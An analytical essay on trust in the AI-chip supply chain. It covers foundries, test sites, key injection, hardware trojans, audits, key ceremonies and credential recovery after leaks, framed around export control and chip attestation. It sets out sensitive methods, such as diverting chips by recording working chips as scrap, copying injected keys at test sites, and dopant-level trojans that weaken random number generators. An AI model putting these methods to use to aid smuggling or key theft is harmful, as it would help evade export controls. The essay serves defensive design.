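On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator published no technical evidence, but pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. It also said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

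Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors for remote access or control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly against building in backdoors or "kill switches", because hackers could find and use them too. His argument is sensible, but a device key that only signs challenges is not a backdoor in this sense, since it can't read a customer's data or turn off the chip. China also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

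Still, a Chinese customer has reason to be wary of Nvidia's root key even if nobody has stolen it. Suppose a bank in Shanghai wants proof that a rented GPU is genuine before sending it confidential data. If the US government forced Nvidia to certify a key belonging to an American intelligence agency, the agency's computer could pose as the GPU. The bank would follow the certificates up to the real root key and find nothing wrong. Keeping the root key secret wouldn't prevent this, because Nvidia itself would be misusing it.

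Attestation can't rule out a backdoor in a real chip either. Nvidia writes the firmware, signs it, and publishes the measurements that verifiers treat as approved. If Nvidia added a hidden function, whether willingly or under orders, it could also approve the new measurement, and the chip would correctly report that it was running approved firmware. The bank could keep its own list of approved measurements and refuse any update it had not examined, but much of Nvidia's firmware is closed, so examining it would be slow and the result uncertain.

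Nvidia can't easily prove that it has never received such an order, and if a court had imposed secrecy, it might not be allowed to disclose one. American officials would have the same difficulty with Huawei if it offered to use certificates issued under its own root key to prove where its AI chips were.

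## How far must foreign fabs and assembly sites be trusted?

A customer who trusts Nvidia also trusts its contractors, because Nvidia doesn't make its own chips. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), suppliers carry out every phase of manufacturing, and the companies that make, package and test its wafers are outside the United States. Their staff could keep chips out of the records or alter the circuits, which a bribed engineer at Nvidia's headquarters could not do.

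### From wafer to server

Nvidia gets its wafers from foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea. It buys memory from Samsung, SK Hynix (also South Korean) and the American company Micron. A process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) joins the processor and its memory in one package. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reported in 2026 that TSMC's CoWoS capacity was the tightest bottleneck in the supply of AI chips. Contractors including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble, test and package the final products.

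Nvidia says its component manufacturing and final assembly are concentrated in China, Hong Kong, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan. It doesn't say what work is done in China, which could involve gaming cards or cables rather than AI accelerators. It also says it is expanding its supply chain into the United States and Latin America.

The annual report doesn't identify who tests the wafers or where the device keys are installed. The H100's key is probably installed at wafer test or final test. The last column of the table is inferred from how such equipment generally works.

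| Stage | Who does it for Nvidia | What staff could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC and Samsung | No keys, because the chips have no power yet; staff could alter the circuits or make extra wafers |
| Wafer test | Not stated; probably TSMC or a specialist test company (inference) | Injected keys and certificate requests; staff could record working chips as failures |
| Packaging | Mainly TSMC (inference from its CoWoS capacity) | Probably no keys; staff could divert chips or confuse their identities |
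| Final test | Contractors, not named separately | The same as at wafer test, but the chips now have their memory and are almost ready to use |
| Board and server assembly | Hon Hai, Wistron, Fabrinet and others | Any keys that the server's processors share; staff could swap boards, but should not be able to read a key already locked in a chip |

The contractor that runs a test site controls the building, the network and usually the testers. Nvidia can supply and sign the test program, but someone with physical access to a tester could still record what passes between the tester and the chip. The recording may include the chip's keys if the site injects them, but it would contain only public keys and certificate requests if the chip generates its own keys.

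Nvidia warns investors that it has limited ability to monitor its suppliers' information security, and that after an incident it might not have direct access to a supplier's systems and logs. Companies write such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, and this one covers all kinds of suppliers, so it isn't evidence that security at a test plant is weak. But missing logs severely hampered the SK Telecom investigation. If someone copied keys at a contractor's site, Nvidia might have to rely on the contractor for evidence, even though the contractor would be under suspicion.

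### Chips that nobody declared

A foundry can make more chips than the designer ordered, or report working chips as failures and keep them. Suppose a wafer holds 60 large AI chips and 42 of them work. A plant that reports only 40 can keep 2,000 chips from every 1,000 wafers. The reported yield is then 67 per cent instead of 70, a difference the designer could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

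A bare chip is not much use, though, until it is packaged with several stacks of scarce memory, which requires a slot on a CoWoS line. The thief would therefore need accomplices at the packaging plant and 2,000 sets of memory taken without anyone noticing. It would be easier to steal chips at final test, where someone can mark a finished package as scrap and take it away.

A smuggler can use an undeclared chip even if it has no device certificate. The chip isn't in any registry, so it can run in China without a location check. The certificate would matter only if the chip needed a valid licence to work.

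Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the same problem for a more ambitious scheme, in which a small security processor attached to each AI chip would enforce international agreements. They propose a registry of fabs, chips and data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for secret production. They are probably right that this requires intelligence work, because the keys in declared chips can't reveal chips that were never declared.

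Scrap is more dangerous if the chip already has its key. SIM makers know this problem. The GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association, lists among its threats the duplicates that can result when nobody destroys a faulty card after making its replacement. Its standard, *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (GSMA, 2024), requires sites to keep track of rejected cards until they destroy them. (A UICC is the physical card that people usually call a SIM.)

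A worse version of this could happen at an AI chip plant. Suppose a chip gets its key at wafer test, and a packaging fault then ruins its arithmetic circuits but leaves its security circuit intact. An insider records this chip as good and a fully working one as scrap. The broken chip goes to the smuggler's data centre in Malaysia, where it answers location checks with its own genuine key, while the working chip goes to China. Nobody has copied a key or issued a false certificate, and the totals match, with one chip recorded as shipped and one as scrapped.

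An outside witness could catch this by reading the electronic identity of each reject before it is destroyed, since the perfect chip would be missing. The plant would need another way to identify rejects too damaged to reply. A timed calculation, like the one for exposing replica servers, would also catch the broken chip.

### A change to the circuit itself

A fab can also alter the design. Engineers call a malicious change a hardware trojan. Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni, Christof Paar and Wayne Burleson gave the best-known demonstration in 2013. In slides for the conference talk, Becker (2013) listed malicious factories, often in another country, as one of the main reasons to study such attacks.

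A transistor's behaviour depends on dopants, small amounts of other elements that the fab adds to the silicon. Becker and his co-authors changed the dopants in some transistors so that parts of the circuit always gave the same output. They added no transistors and moved no wires. They said, in a passage quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, that the altered circuit looked legitimate on every wiring layer, so it would resist detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good.

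Their first target was the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. That generator collects random bits from electrical noise and uses them to fill two 128-bit registers, K and c. It then encrypts c with K, using the standard cipher AES:

output = AES(K, c).

The trojan fixed all of K and all but n bits of c at values known to the attacker. The attacker then had to try at most 2ⁿ possibilities to predict an output, compared with about 2¹²⁸ for an unmodified generator.

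The altered generator still passed statistical tests from the US standards agency NIST, because AES produces random-looking output even when its inputs vary very little. It also passed the processor's built-in self-test, which runs the circuit on known inputs and compares a short checksum of the output with the expected value, because the attackers could choose fixed values that gave the correct checksum.

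On-chip key generation does not defend against this, because whoever designed the trojan can work out each private key from the public key. If n is 32, there are about 4 billion possible keys. A GPU trying a trillion keys a day, the rate assumed earlier for a faulty generator, would get through them in about six minutes. The attacker could check each candidate's public key against a list of every chip's public key, so one search would recover the private keys for the whole series.

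An authority with a full registry might notice, because 100,000 chips would produce, on average, about one pair of identical keys. A patient attacker would therefore choose a larger n. With n = 48, the search would take 256 GPUs about a day, and even a million chips would produce, on average, only about 0.002 such pairs.

Injected keys would resist this trojan because their randomness comes from the vendor's HSM, which is a reason to prefer injection when the fab is untrusted. But an untrusted test site could record keys as they are injected, which is a reason to generate them on the chip. A chip could instead combine random data from the HSM with its own, so that an attacker would need both a trojan inserted at the fab and a recording from the test site.

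Finding the trojan is possible but slow. *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara et al., 2014) showed that different dopants are visible under a scanning electron microscope or a focused ion beam, which Becker et al. had assumed they were not. The team used a chip built for the experiment, so they knew what they were looking for. Someone inspecting an AI chip would have to cut it open and find perhaps a few hundred altered transistors among tens of billions. If the fab had altered every chip, though, inspecting one would be enough.

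That also undermines tests that compare a suspect chip with a good one. Becker asks in the slides where the good chip would come from. If the change is in the masks (the stencils a fab uses to print every wafer), there is no good chip to compare against.

Metzger (2013), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, argued that chip companies should give access to the raw output of their random number generators. He said the problem was having to trust every individual in a long supply chain, not distrust of the engineers. Raw access would help, but the dopant-level trojan did not alter the noise source, so the raw bits would look healthy. A tester would have to calculate what the rest of the circuit should have produced from those bits and compare that with the actual output.

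Such an attack would be very hard to carry out at an advanced fab. The foundry receives the chip's layout as geometric shapes, so the attackers would have to find the random number generator among them and work out how the chip uses its output. They would have to change the mask data before the plant checked the finished masks against it, which would probably take people in several departments. The change would also have to escape the notice of engineers who routinely cut open faulty chips to find out why they failed. Advanced chips use fin-shaped transistors, and fabs build the n-type and p-type versions partly from different materials, so swapping one for the other may be harder to hide than in the older flat transistors that Becker and his co-authors studied.

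Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues said in the longer version of the paper, *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (2014), that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. That is weak reassurance about an attack designed to escape notice. Still, altering a production mask is far harder than opening files on a laptop, which is all the engineers in the TSMC leak had to do. A smuggler would almost certainly bribe someone at a test site instead. An intelligence agency might think the trojan was worth several years' work, because it would expose every key in a generation of chips.

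### Ways to rely less on the site

Hardware metering lets the designer count the chips a fab makes. In the active version, the designer builds a lock into the circuit, and each chip gets a random identifier from small differences in its silicon. The fab sends the identifier to the designer, who calculates an unlock code that works only on that chip. A fab that made 2,000 extra chips would have to ask the designer for a code for each one.

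But the fab has the whole layout and can study the lock. Researchers have defeated many circuit locks with only the layout and one unlocked chip, using software to find inputs that rule out wrong codes until only the right one is left. A fab willing to change the masks could remove the lock. Metering also doesn't prevent the scrap fraud, because a plant can unlock a chip, report that it failed the next test and sell it.

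Secure split test deals with part of that problem by having the designer, rather than the plant, decide which chips pass. The plant tests each chip while it is still locked, and the chip scrambles its results so that only the designer can read them. The designer sends an unlock code only if the chip has passed, so a chip recorded as a failure at this stage stays locked.

This makes testing slower and hides results that a fab uses to find faults in its own process. AI chips are also awkward to test this way because makers often sell partly defective ones with the bad sections turned off, so the designer has to send back more than a pass or fail. A plant can still claim that an unlocked chip broke later, during packaging or assembly. Neither technique stops a site from copying injected keys.

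Split manufacturing makes it harder to alter the design. An advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lower layers of wiring, and a trusted foundry with older equipment adds the upper layers. The first foundry never sees all the connections, so it would have trouble locating the random number generator. But *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) explains that the first foundry can often infer the missing connections, because design software arranges circuits in predictable ways. For AI chips, sending half-finished wafers to a second fab would probably be too slow and expensive.

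Encrypted delivery protects injected keys from the tester. The chip first generates a temporary key pair, and the delivery then works like this:

1. The chip sends its temporary public key through the tester to the vendor's HSM.
2. The HSM encrypts a device key so that only the holder of the matching temporary private key can read it.
3. The tester passes the encrypted device key to the chip, which decrypts it and burns it into its fuses.

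The tester handles only encrypted data, but a malicious tester could send the HSM its own temporary public key. It could then decrypt the device key that the HSM returns, encrypt it again for the chip and pass it on without the chip or the HSM detecting the attack.

The vendor can prevent this by having the HSM sign each encrypted device key together with the temporary public key it received. The chip checks the signature and rejects the delivery if the public key isn't its own. A malicious tester can still get a device key for itself, but it can't put the same key into a chip, so the vendor can detect the extra identity by comparing the number of keys issued with the number of chips. This method also depends on the chip's random number generator, because anyone who could predict the temporary private key could decrypt the device key.

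The vendor could also leave the chips without keys until they reach a site it trusts more. In February 2026 the US government licensed Nvidia to ship small numbers of H200 chips to particular Chinese customers, on condition that the chips first went through an inspection in the United States. Chips that have to stop there anyway could get their keys during the stop. The licence is more a legal precedent than a practical one, since Nvidia had earned nothing under it when it published its annual report.

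Late provisioning also has drawbacks. Contractors may already have soldered the chips into servers, so the site would have to handle heavy racks and deal with failures that a test plant would have caught earlier. The chips would have to travel with the route for loading a key still open, and a chip without a key can't prove that it is the one that left Taiwan. One site would also handle every key, which would make its staff more attractive targets for bribery. If the chips generated their own keys there, a trojan inserted at the fab would still make those keys predictable.

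Aarne and Petrie would add people and randomness to these technical measures. They suggest that representatives of rival countries watch production in person and through cameras, that a different organisation from the manufacturer test the security processors, and that chips from each production line go to test sites chosen at random. Inspectors would also test about one finished device in 1,000 thoroughly and compare images of its circuits with the approved design. If the sampling rate is p and someone slips in n altered devices, the chance that the sample includes at least one is

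1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The calculated chance of detection is 63 per cent for 1,000 altered devices and less than 10 per cent for 100. Inspection cannot detect copied keys, because copying a key leaves no mark on the chip that a microscope could reveal.

Another of their suggestions, giving each customer a random selection of devices, works better against copying because nobody could arrange to buy a compromised batch. Suppose an insider has copied the keys of 2,000 chips out of 100,000, and the smuggler orders 2,000. With random allocation, only about 40 of those the smuggler receives will have copied keys. This defence is cheap and effective provided the people who allocate the chips are honest. It fails if the thief has a master secret or a trojan that exposes the whole series.

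### What a site audit can establish

SIM makers and smart card companies have long had to convince customers that a distant factory handles secrets properly, and they usually do so with audits. The GSMA's voluntary scheme for SIM production dates back to at least 2003. It covers generating the secret data and loading it into the cards, but not designing, manufacturing or testing the chips. A certificate is therefore no evidence that the chips are free of trojans or that the fab declared every wafer.

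The scheme's audit manual, also called *Security Accreditation Scheme for UICC Production* (GSMA, 2023), describes the visit. Two auditors from different companies come on dates agreed with the site, which has paid in advance. They normally settle the agenda at least a week beforehand. The site tells them which areas handle sensitive material, and they can ask it to show that other areas don't. They read documents, interview staff and may send test files through the system. A first certificate normally lasts one year and a renewal lasts two. A new site can get a nine-month provisional certificate before it has any live production.

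GSMA's *SAS Consolidated Security Requirements and Guidelines* (2023) says that auditors also look for evidence that the controls are sustainable and in regular use. Good written procedures alone are therefore not enough to pass. Certified sites must also have a process for telling outside parties about incidents at the site that might affect them, according to a GSMA answer reproduced in Security Explorations' *GSMA Inquiry*, but this helps only if the site notices the incident.

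Site audits under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, reach further back into manufacturing. Germany's information security agency, BSI, has certified a wafer fab until June 2028 (*GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden*, 2026) and a wafer test centre in Taiwan that belongs to the contractor Amkor (*Amkor Taiwan*, 2025). Foreign sites of the kind that might handle AI chips can therefore pass such an audit.

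*Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out the European rules for these audits. The rules were written for smart cards and similar devices that face a highly capable attacker. For larger products, such as security modules in a protective box, auditors must visit the site that loads the first keys but need not visit every factory that supplies a component. A site may leave out a required measure if it can justify doing so.

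TSMC has several of these certificates, which differ in scope. In 2021 TSMC listed six plants with site certificates, including two that do packaging and testing. Three others, among them Fab 18A, had only product certificates, which result from an audit of a particular customer's chip. A product certificate for a passport chip made at Fab 18A would not show how the plant handles an Nvidia GPU. TSMC said its certified procedures ran from mask-making to wafer testing and scrap, the stages relevant to the threats described here. TSMC's *Information Security* page says the company continues to obtain Common Criteria certificates.

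Nvidia writes that its suppliers have ISO certificates in areas such as fabrication, quality control and testing, but it doesn't mention key provisioning there. An export authority that wanted audited provisioning would probably have to ask for it, and could reasonably start with the smart card rules.

An audit can show that a site has an HSM and uses it, that two people have to approve sensitive steps, and that staff can account for rejects. It can also reveal that a plant injects keys when the contract requires on-chip generation, although Estonia's auditors missed this. It can't show that nobody has copied a key. A five-day visit every two years covers about 1 per cent of working days, and an insider who knows the dates can follow the rules that week.

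Records could cover the rest of the time, but the GSMA standard expects sites to keep a batch's production history available for only up to 12 months, much less than an AI chip's working life. BSI states on the Dresden certificate that the certificate applies only to that site and is neither an endorsement nor a warranty of it. An export authority should read such certificates as evidence of good practice at one site.

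### If someone seizes the site

An army could occupy a provisioning site, or a government could send in the police. How the site provisions its chips determines what they would find. The table describes a site that follows its stated design and has kept no secret copies.

| Design | Secrets at the site | What the seizure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Injection from a local stock | Device keys waiting for chips | All the keys in stock |
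| Injection on demand from an HSM abroad | One key at a time, and credentials for the HSM | New keys, until the vendor cuts the connection |
| Derivation from a master secret held locally | The master secret | Every chip in the series, including those already sold |
| On-chip generation with a local CA | The CA's signing key, in an HSM | No device keys, but false certificates until verifiers stop trusting the CA |
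| On-chip generation with a CA abroad | Credentials for requesting certificates | No device keys, but false certificates until the vendor cuts the connection |
| Provisioning at a later site | None | Chips without keys |

The hypothetical plant with a week's stock would lose 70,000 keys. The vendor could revoke them with little disruption, because no customer would have a chip that used them. Losing the master secret would be far worse, since it would discredit chips in data centres all over the world. A vendor that derives keys from a master secret should therefore keep that secret out of the country where it tests the chips.

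If soldiers took over a site, the vendor would probably notice and could disconnect it within minutes. The vendor might not learn of a police raid. If prosecutors forbade the contractor to disclose it, the vendor would go on trusting the site.

A CA's HSM gives some protection, but the occupiers may also have captured the employees who hold the smartcards and know the PINs. If the HSM also requires approval from someone in another country, those employees can't operate it, even at gunpoint. The vendor also needs to keep its own record abroad of every certificate issued before the seizure. Without one, verifiers couldn't tell the occupiers' backdated certificates from genuine ones.

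An occupying army might find a fab's chips and masks more valuable than its keys. At the $37,500 a chip paid in the Russian smuggling deal, a week's output of 70,000 chips would be worth about $2.6 billion, and the army could use them at home without attesting to anyone. The fab would also contain the masks for making more chips, although it would soon need imported materials and spare parts.

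## Which safeguards work, and can a fleet recover from a breach?

An HSM that needs approval from someone abroad is hard to misuse, even for soldiers who occupy the building. Certificate authorities (CAs) have a formal procedure for dividing control like this, which they use mainly to protect their most important keys from their own staff.

### Key ceremonies and corrupt custodians

A key ceremony is a scripted session in which several people create or use a key in front of witnesses. The best-known ceremonies protect the key at the top of the internet's naming system. Computers use that key to check that the address they receive for a website is genuine. IANA, the organisation that manages the system, issues seven smartcards for each HSM to people outside its staff. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, three of those cards must be present before anyone can use the key. Two other people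 open two safes, one containing the HSMs and the other the credentials that activate them.

In *Signing the root in public* (2025), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, one outside participant described the job as watching the whole session, checking the seals and serial numbers on tamper-evident bags, and bringing a physical key to one of the inner boxes. The rule for recovering certain master material is stricter. BTW Media reports that it requires five of the seven people who hold recovery shares.

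A chip maker could protect its root key in the same way. Suppose five custodians each hold a smartcard, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being corrupt. (The figure is purely illustrative.) If any one of them could use the key alone, the chance of having at least one corrupt custodian would be

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 22.6 per cent.

If the HSM requires three cards, a thief needs at least three corrupt custodians, and the chance of that is

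10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12 per cent.

The terms cover exactly three, four and five corrupt custodians, and the 10 and the 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four custodians from the five. Requiring three cards therefore cuts the risk by a factor of nearly 200. Requiring all five would cut it much further, but a single absence would then stop a ceremony. If each custodian misses one ceremony in ten, 41 per cent of ceremonies would be stopped, compared with less than 1 per cent when three cards are enough.

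All of this assumes that the custodians are independent, which is often untrue. The first AT&T employee whom Muhammad Fahd bribed was also supposed to recruit colleagues, and a government can put pressure on everyone within its borders at once. If each custodian's risk is still 5 per cent, but 1 percentage point of it comes from a single event that would corrupt all five, such as a secret court order, the chance of three or more corrupt custodians is about 1.06 per cent. That is about nine times the chance if they were independent. If the whole 5 per cent came from such events, five custodians would be no safer than one.

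Encryption Consulting, a company that sells help with these ceremonies, says that many businesses require three of five or three of seven custodians. It recommends a quorum too large to be filled from one team or reporting chain. This is good advice against bribery but doesn't protect enough against compulsion. A chip maker worried about governments would want custodians in several countries, including some who don't work for it and can refuse an improper order from its managers.

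A ceremony might occupy a few people for a day, which is acceptable for a root key that the manufacturer rarely uses. It is far too slow for the intermediate key that certifies thousands of chips a day, and CAs are tempted to leave such keys switched on, as DigiNotar did. Three of the custodians could instead authorise the HSM each day to sign a quota of 10,000 certificates and then stop. An intruder could use only what remained of that day's quota, and staff should notice the intrusion when the plant ran out of certificates for real chips.

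Witnesses also can't see inside the HSM. If its key-generation code had a flaw like the one in Infineon's library, the HSM would produce a weak key and the witnesses would still sign a record that everything had gone correctly. Encryption Consulting advises recording the HSM's serial number and firmware version, which would at least help the CA work out later which keys the flaw affected.

### Splitting the key itself

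Even with a quorum of smartcards, the whole key sits inside one HSM. Threshold signing avoids this by giving each of several machines a share of the key. A set number of them must cooperate to produce a signature, and the whole key never has to exist in one place.

The simplest version uses RSA, in which signing a message m means calculating mᵈ mod N, where d is the private key. The CA splits d into three numbers, a, b and c, that add up to d, and gives one to each of three machines. Each machine raises m to the power of its own share, and anyone can then multiply the results:

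mᵃ × mᵇ × mᶜ = mᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ = mᵈ (mod N).

In a small example, N = 33 and d = 7, which is split into shares of 1, 2 and 4. To sign m = 2, the machines calculate 2¹ = 2, 2² = 4 and 2⁴ = 16. The product is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33, so the signature is 29. A verifier can check it using the public exponent, 3, because 29³ divided by 33 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message.

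All three machines have to take part in this version. To let any three of five machines sign, the CA can choose a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the private key, and give each machine one point on the curve. Three points determine a parabola, so any three of the machines' points are enough to calculate the key. In the arithmetic real systems use, two points leave every possible key equally likely. The machines can make partial signatures from their points without anyone reconstructing the key. They can also choose the curve jointly at the start, so that nobody ever knows the whole key.

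Threshold signing produces an ordinary signature, so chips and verifiers don't need to change. If police or an army seize one machine, they get a key share that is useless alone. That makes threshold signing a better defence than a single HSM for a CA with foreign sites.

Threshold signing doesn't protect against a false request if every machine signs whatever it receives, as DigiNotar's CA software did. The operator of each machine has to check requests against records that the other operators don't control. For example, one could check that the chip's serial number appears in the foundry's records, and another that the chip passed its final test. Certifying 10,000 chips a day means one about every nine seconds, so computers could easily do these checks. The manufacturer would have to pay for several secure sites, and production would stop if too many of them lost their connection. Threshold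 signing also wouldn't stop someone who copies device keys from an injection line, because they don't need the CA.

### Counting certificates against chips

If false requests still get through, the manufacturer can look for them by comparing the number of certificates with the number of chips. How well this works depends largely on when the manufacturer issues the certificates.

Suppose a manufacturer certifies one million parts before final test and 4 per cent of them then fail, leaving 960,000 good chips and 40,000 certificates that belong to scrap. If an insider had slipped 2,000 false certificates into that million, the plant would seem to have scrapped about 4.2 per cent of its parts. Failure rates can easily vary by 0.2 percentage points for innocent reasons, and that is enough to hide the 2,000 false identities.

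Certifying chips only after they pass final test removes that allowance. The number of certificates should then equal the number of good chips. A chip could still generate its key earlier, since only the certificate has to wait. The main drawback is that this requires a dependable connection between the final test site and the CA. Contractors will break some chips later while building servers, but by then each chip has a serial number and a test result, so its loss is easier to trace.

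A manufacturer that can't change the order can match individual identities instead of totals. It would revoke every certificate whose serial number didn't belong to a chip that passed testing, so an insider would have to falsify a test result for each false certificate. Secure split test, in which the designer decides which chips pass, would also give the designer its own list of the chips that failed.

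The counts are more convincing if they come from separate companies. The foundry knows how many wafers it delivered. Each model of AI chip uses a fixed number of memory stacks per package, and the memory makers know how many stacks they sold for each model. Most of these records already exist because the companies bill each other, so counting is probably the cheapest safeguard against false certificates, though it can't detect copied keys.

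### Publishing device certificates

Outsiders could do some of the counting if the manufacturer entered every device certificate in a public log. As with the logs for web certificates, nobody could change past entries unnoticed. A verifier would reject any chip whose certificate was not in the log. Browsers don't request inclusion proofs from logs, partly to protect users' privacy, but an export authority could, because it already knows which chip it is checking.

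A log would be particularly useful after a break-in like DigiNotar's, where the intruder could have backdated certificates. The manufacturer could use it to show which certificates existed before the intruder arrived, then recertify their public keys under a new CA.

The main objection to such logs is commercial secrecy. *Atlas* (2026), a proposal for authenticating internet-connected devices from different vendors, warns that they could expose a vendor's inventory to competitors. It notes that a log entry doesn't show whether a certificate is in use, so a vendor could create extra certificates as decoys. This would be a bad idea for AI chips, because decoys would make the count meaningless and a smuggler's false certificate would look like another decoy.

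A chip maker could instead give the full log to the export authority and publish only a signed 32-byte summary each day. The summary would not reveal the number of chips or their serial numbers, but it would lock in that day's entries, so nobody could add a backdated certificate without being detected. The public could not search the log, but this is a small loss because the authority would have to do most of the searching anyway.

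### A new key at delivery

If someone copied a chip's key at the factory, the chip's certificate and log entry would still be correct. The strongest protection against such copies is a further key, which the chip creates only after it reaches the buyer. Enrolling this delivery key would work roughly like this:

1. An inspector whom the export authority trusts visits the data centre and sets each chip a timed calculation that only a real AI chip could finish.
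2. The chip generates a new key pair from fresh random data and keeps the private key where the owner can't read it.
3. The inspector reads the public key from the chip over a direct connection and adds it to the authority's registry.
4. From then on, the verifier accepts the chip only if it signs with the new key.

A smuggler with a copy of the factory key could no longer impersonate the chip. Chips that disappeared on the way to the data centre would never enrol, so the authority would know they were missing. If the smuggler moved chips after they enrolled, the delivery keys would go with them and the timing would reveal the move.

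The visit is essential because if chips could enrol over the internet by signing with their factory keys, a computer with a copied key could enrol in place of the real chip. The new key also has to depend on something the factory never knew. Caliptra's field entropy could provide this, as long as the chip or the inspector, not the owner, supplies the random data.

Corrupt inspectors and attacks on the finished chip remain threats. A trojan in the random number generator could also make the delivery key predictable, although inspectors could reduce that risk by adding random data from their own equipment. The visits are the largest cost, but Nvidia says it will check customer sites in person after shipment, so some visits may happen anyway. Existing chips are a harder problem, because Nvidia has published no way to add such a key to an H100.

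Combining factory checks with delivery keys would force a smuggler to get help in two places. Aarne and Petrie go further in their plan for overseeing production under an international agreement. They suggest locking manufacturing machines to an approved chip design, so that changing it requires an international representative's permission. To get altered devices past their full set of checks, an attacker would have to compromise several machines unnoticed, add a backdoor to particular batches, and rig the random allocation so that those batches went to a corrupt test site. The final sample would also have to miss the altered devices. Few smugglers could manage all this, but it would be much easier for a government that had the factory and the test sites on its territory, for the same reason that it could put pressure on five custodians at once.

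### How Android stopped sending secrets to factories

When safeguards fail, a manufacturer may have to replace keys in devices that customers are already using. Google redesigned Android attestation partly for this purpose, since under the old system it could only revoke a leaked key and cut off every phone that shared it. Bires (2022), in *Upgrading Android Attestation*, describes the new method, remote key provisioning:

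1. Each phone generates a permanent key pair, and the factory reads out only the public key.
2. The manufacturer uploads the public key to Google.
3. When the owner first connects the phone to the internet, the phone generates new attestation keys and requests certificates for them. It signs the request with its permanent private key.
4. Google checks the signature against the uploaded public key and issues certificates that generally last up to two months.
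5. The phone requests new certificates when the old ones expire or its supply of keys runs out.

The factory no longer loads private attestation keys into phones, so it has no keyboxes to leak. Google can also refuse certificates to phones running software with a known flaw, and start issuing them again once the owners have updated the software.

Manufacturers can certify the permanent public keys themselves instead of uploading them, but the Android Open Source Project's *Remote Provisioning HAL* recommends against it. Manufacturers that chose to certify keys would first have to pass an audit of the factory's physical security, its CA and HSM, and its incident response plans. Uploading a list is simpler, but an insider could add a laptop's public key to it. The project plans a later phase in which the chip vendor also extracts or certifies the key at its own site. If Google then required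 the two records to match, the insider would need an accomplice at the other company. The same check could be used for AI chips, with the test site and the server assembler each reading the key.

The change has taken years. Bires expected Android 13 to make remote provisioning mandatory, but Google's *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation* describes it as still optional under Android 15. Only phones that launch with Android 16 rely on it entirely.

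Phones with the new system can change even their root key remotely. Google scheduled a new root for 1 February 2026 and gave these phones until 10 April to switch to it completely. Bayton, writing after the deadline, warned that any verifier without the new root would now reject most modern phones. Older phones with factory-installed keys can't switch, so verifiers have to keep trusting the old root too.

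Two-month certificates would suit location checks. A thief who copied only an attestation key could use it for two months at most, and the authority would soon notice a chip that had missed its renewal. But a thief who copied the permanent key could keep renewing the certificate for as long as the manufacturer believed the chip was genuine. Data centres that keep their AI chips off the internet would need a way to reach the renewal server.

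### Intel's reissued credentials

Intel has more experience replacing credentials in chips already in use. Researchers have exploited hardware flaws to extract attestation keys from its processors more than once, including in *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) and in a later attack called SGAxe, reported by The Hacker News (2020). After SGAxe, Intel planned to invalidate every attestation key it had previously signed, according to a copy of the Hacker News article on Vulners.

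Intel calls this process a trusted computing base (TCB) recovery. *TEE* (Anati, 2016), a talk by an Intel engineer, explains that each security fix raises a version number in the firmware, and the processor derives new provisioning keys from its permanent root key. As with AMD's chips, the old firmware can't calculate the new keys. The processor then contacts Intel and registers a new attestation key. On ordinary PCs, Intel has used a similar process for a separate security processor, and background software requests the new keys automatically.

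Recoveries have become routine. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists five between February 2024 and February 2026, ending with number 21. In August 2026, Intel (2026) announced plans for another to fix a flaw in some Xeon 6 server processors. Operators usually have to install new firmware, and some fixes also require a restart. During recovery 19, Intel mistakenly required a more disruptive update than some older processors needed. It corrected the error and told operators to fetch new certificates.

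Intel issues new certificates as soon as it discloses a flaw, but by default its service gives verifiers the old standard for another 12 months. For recovery 21, the default changes on 10 February 2027. Intel says that switching immediately could deny service to a large share of users who have not updated their machines. Fortanix, a security software company, notes that the old and new standards used to overlap for at most six weeks. With a longer overlap, someone can show a verifier the old standard and make an unpatched server look up to date.

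An export authority should therefore ask for the new standard immediately and set its own deadline for updates. A year would be too long, because the deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia took six months.

For servers with several processors, Intel lets owners choose between easier recovery and better protection from insiders. If the owner registers a server directly, Intel stores the server's root keys and can derive the public keys for future certificates from them. Under the second option, Intel discards the root keys after deriving the public key it needs, so the owner has to submit them again after a recovery. The certificate records which option applies. An owner worried about a thief inside Intel should choose the second option, but one with thousands of servers might prefer to avoid the extra work.

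A TCB recovery helps only if the permanent secret is still safe. Someone who copied Intel's database of provisioning secrets could calculate each processor's new key as easily as the old one, however many times Intel raised the version number.

A leak from a single processor is a more awkward case. In 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that could extract the key that certifies a processor's attestations. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asked how to recover from such a leak and pointed out that someone could have attacked a second-hand processor months or years before its new owner installed it. The post had no replies as of November 2025. Going by Anati's account, a higher version number should give the processor a key that the thief can't calculate, but Intel is unlikely to start a recovery across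 a whole product line because of one chip and would more likely revoke that chip's certificate.

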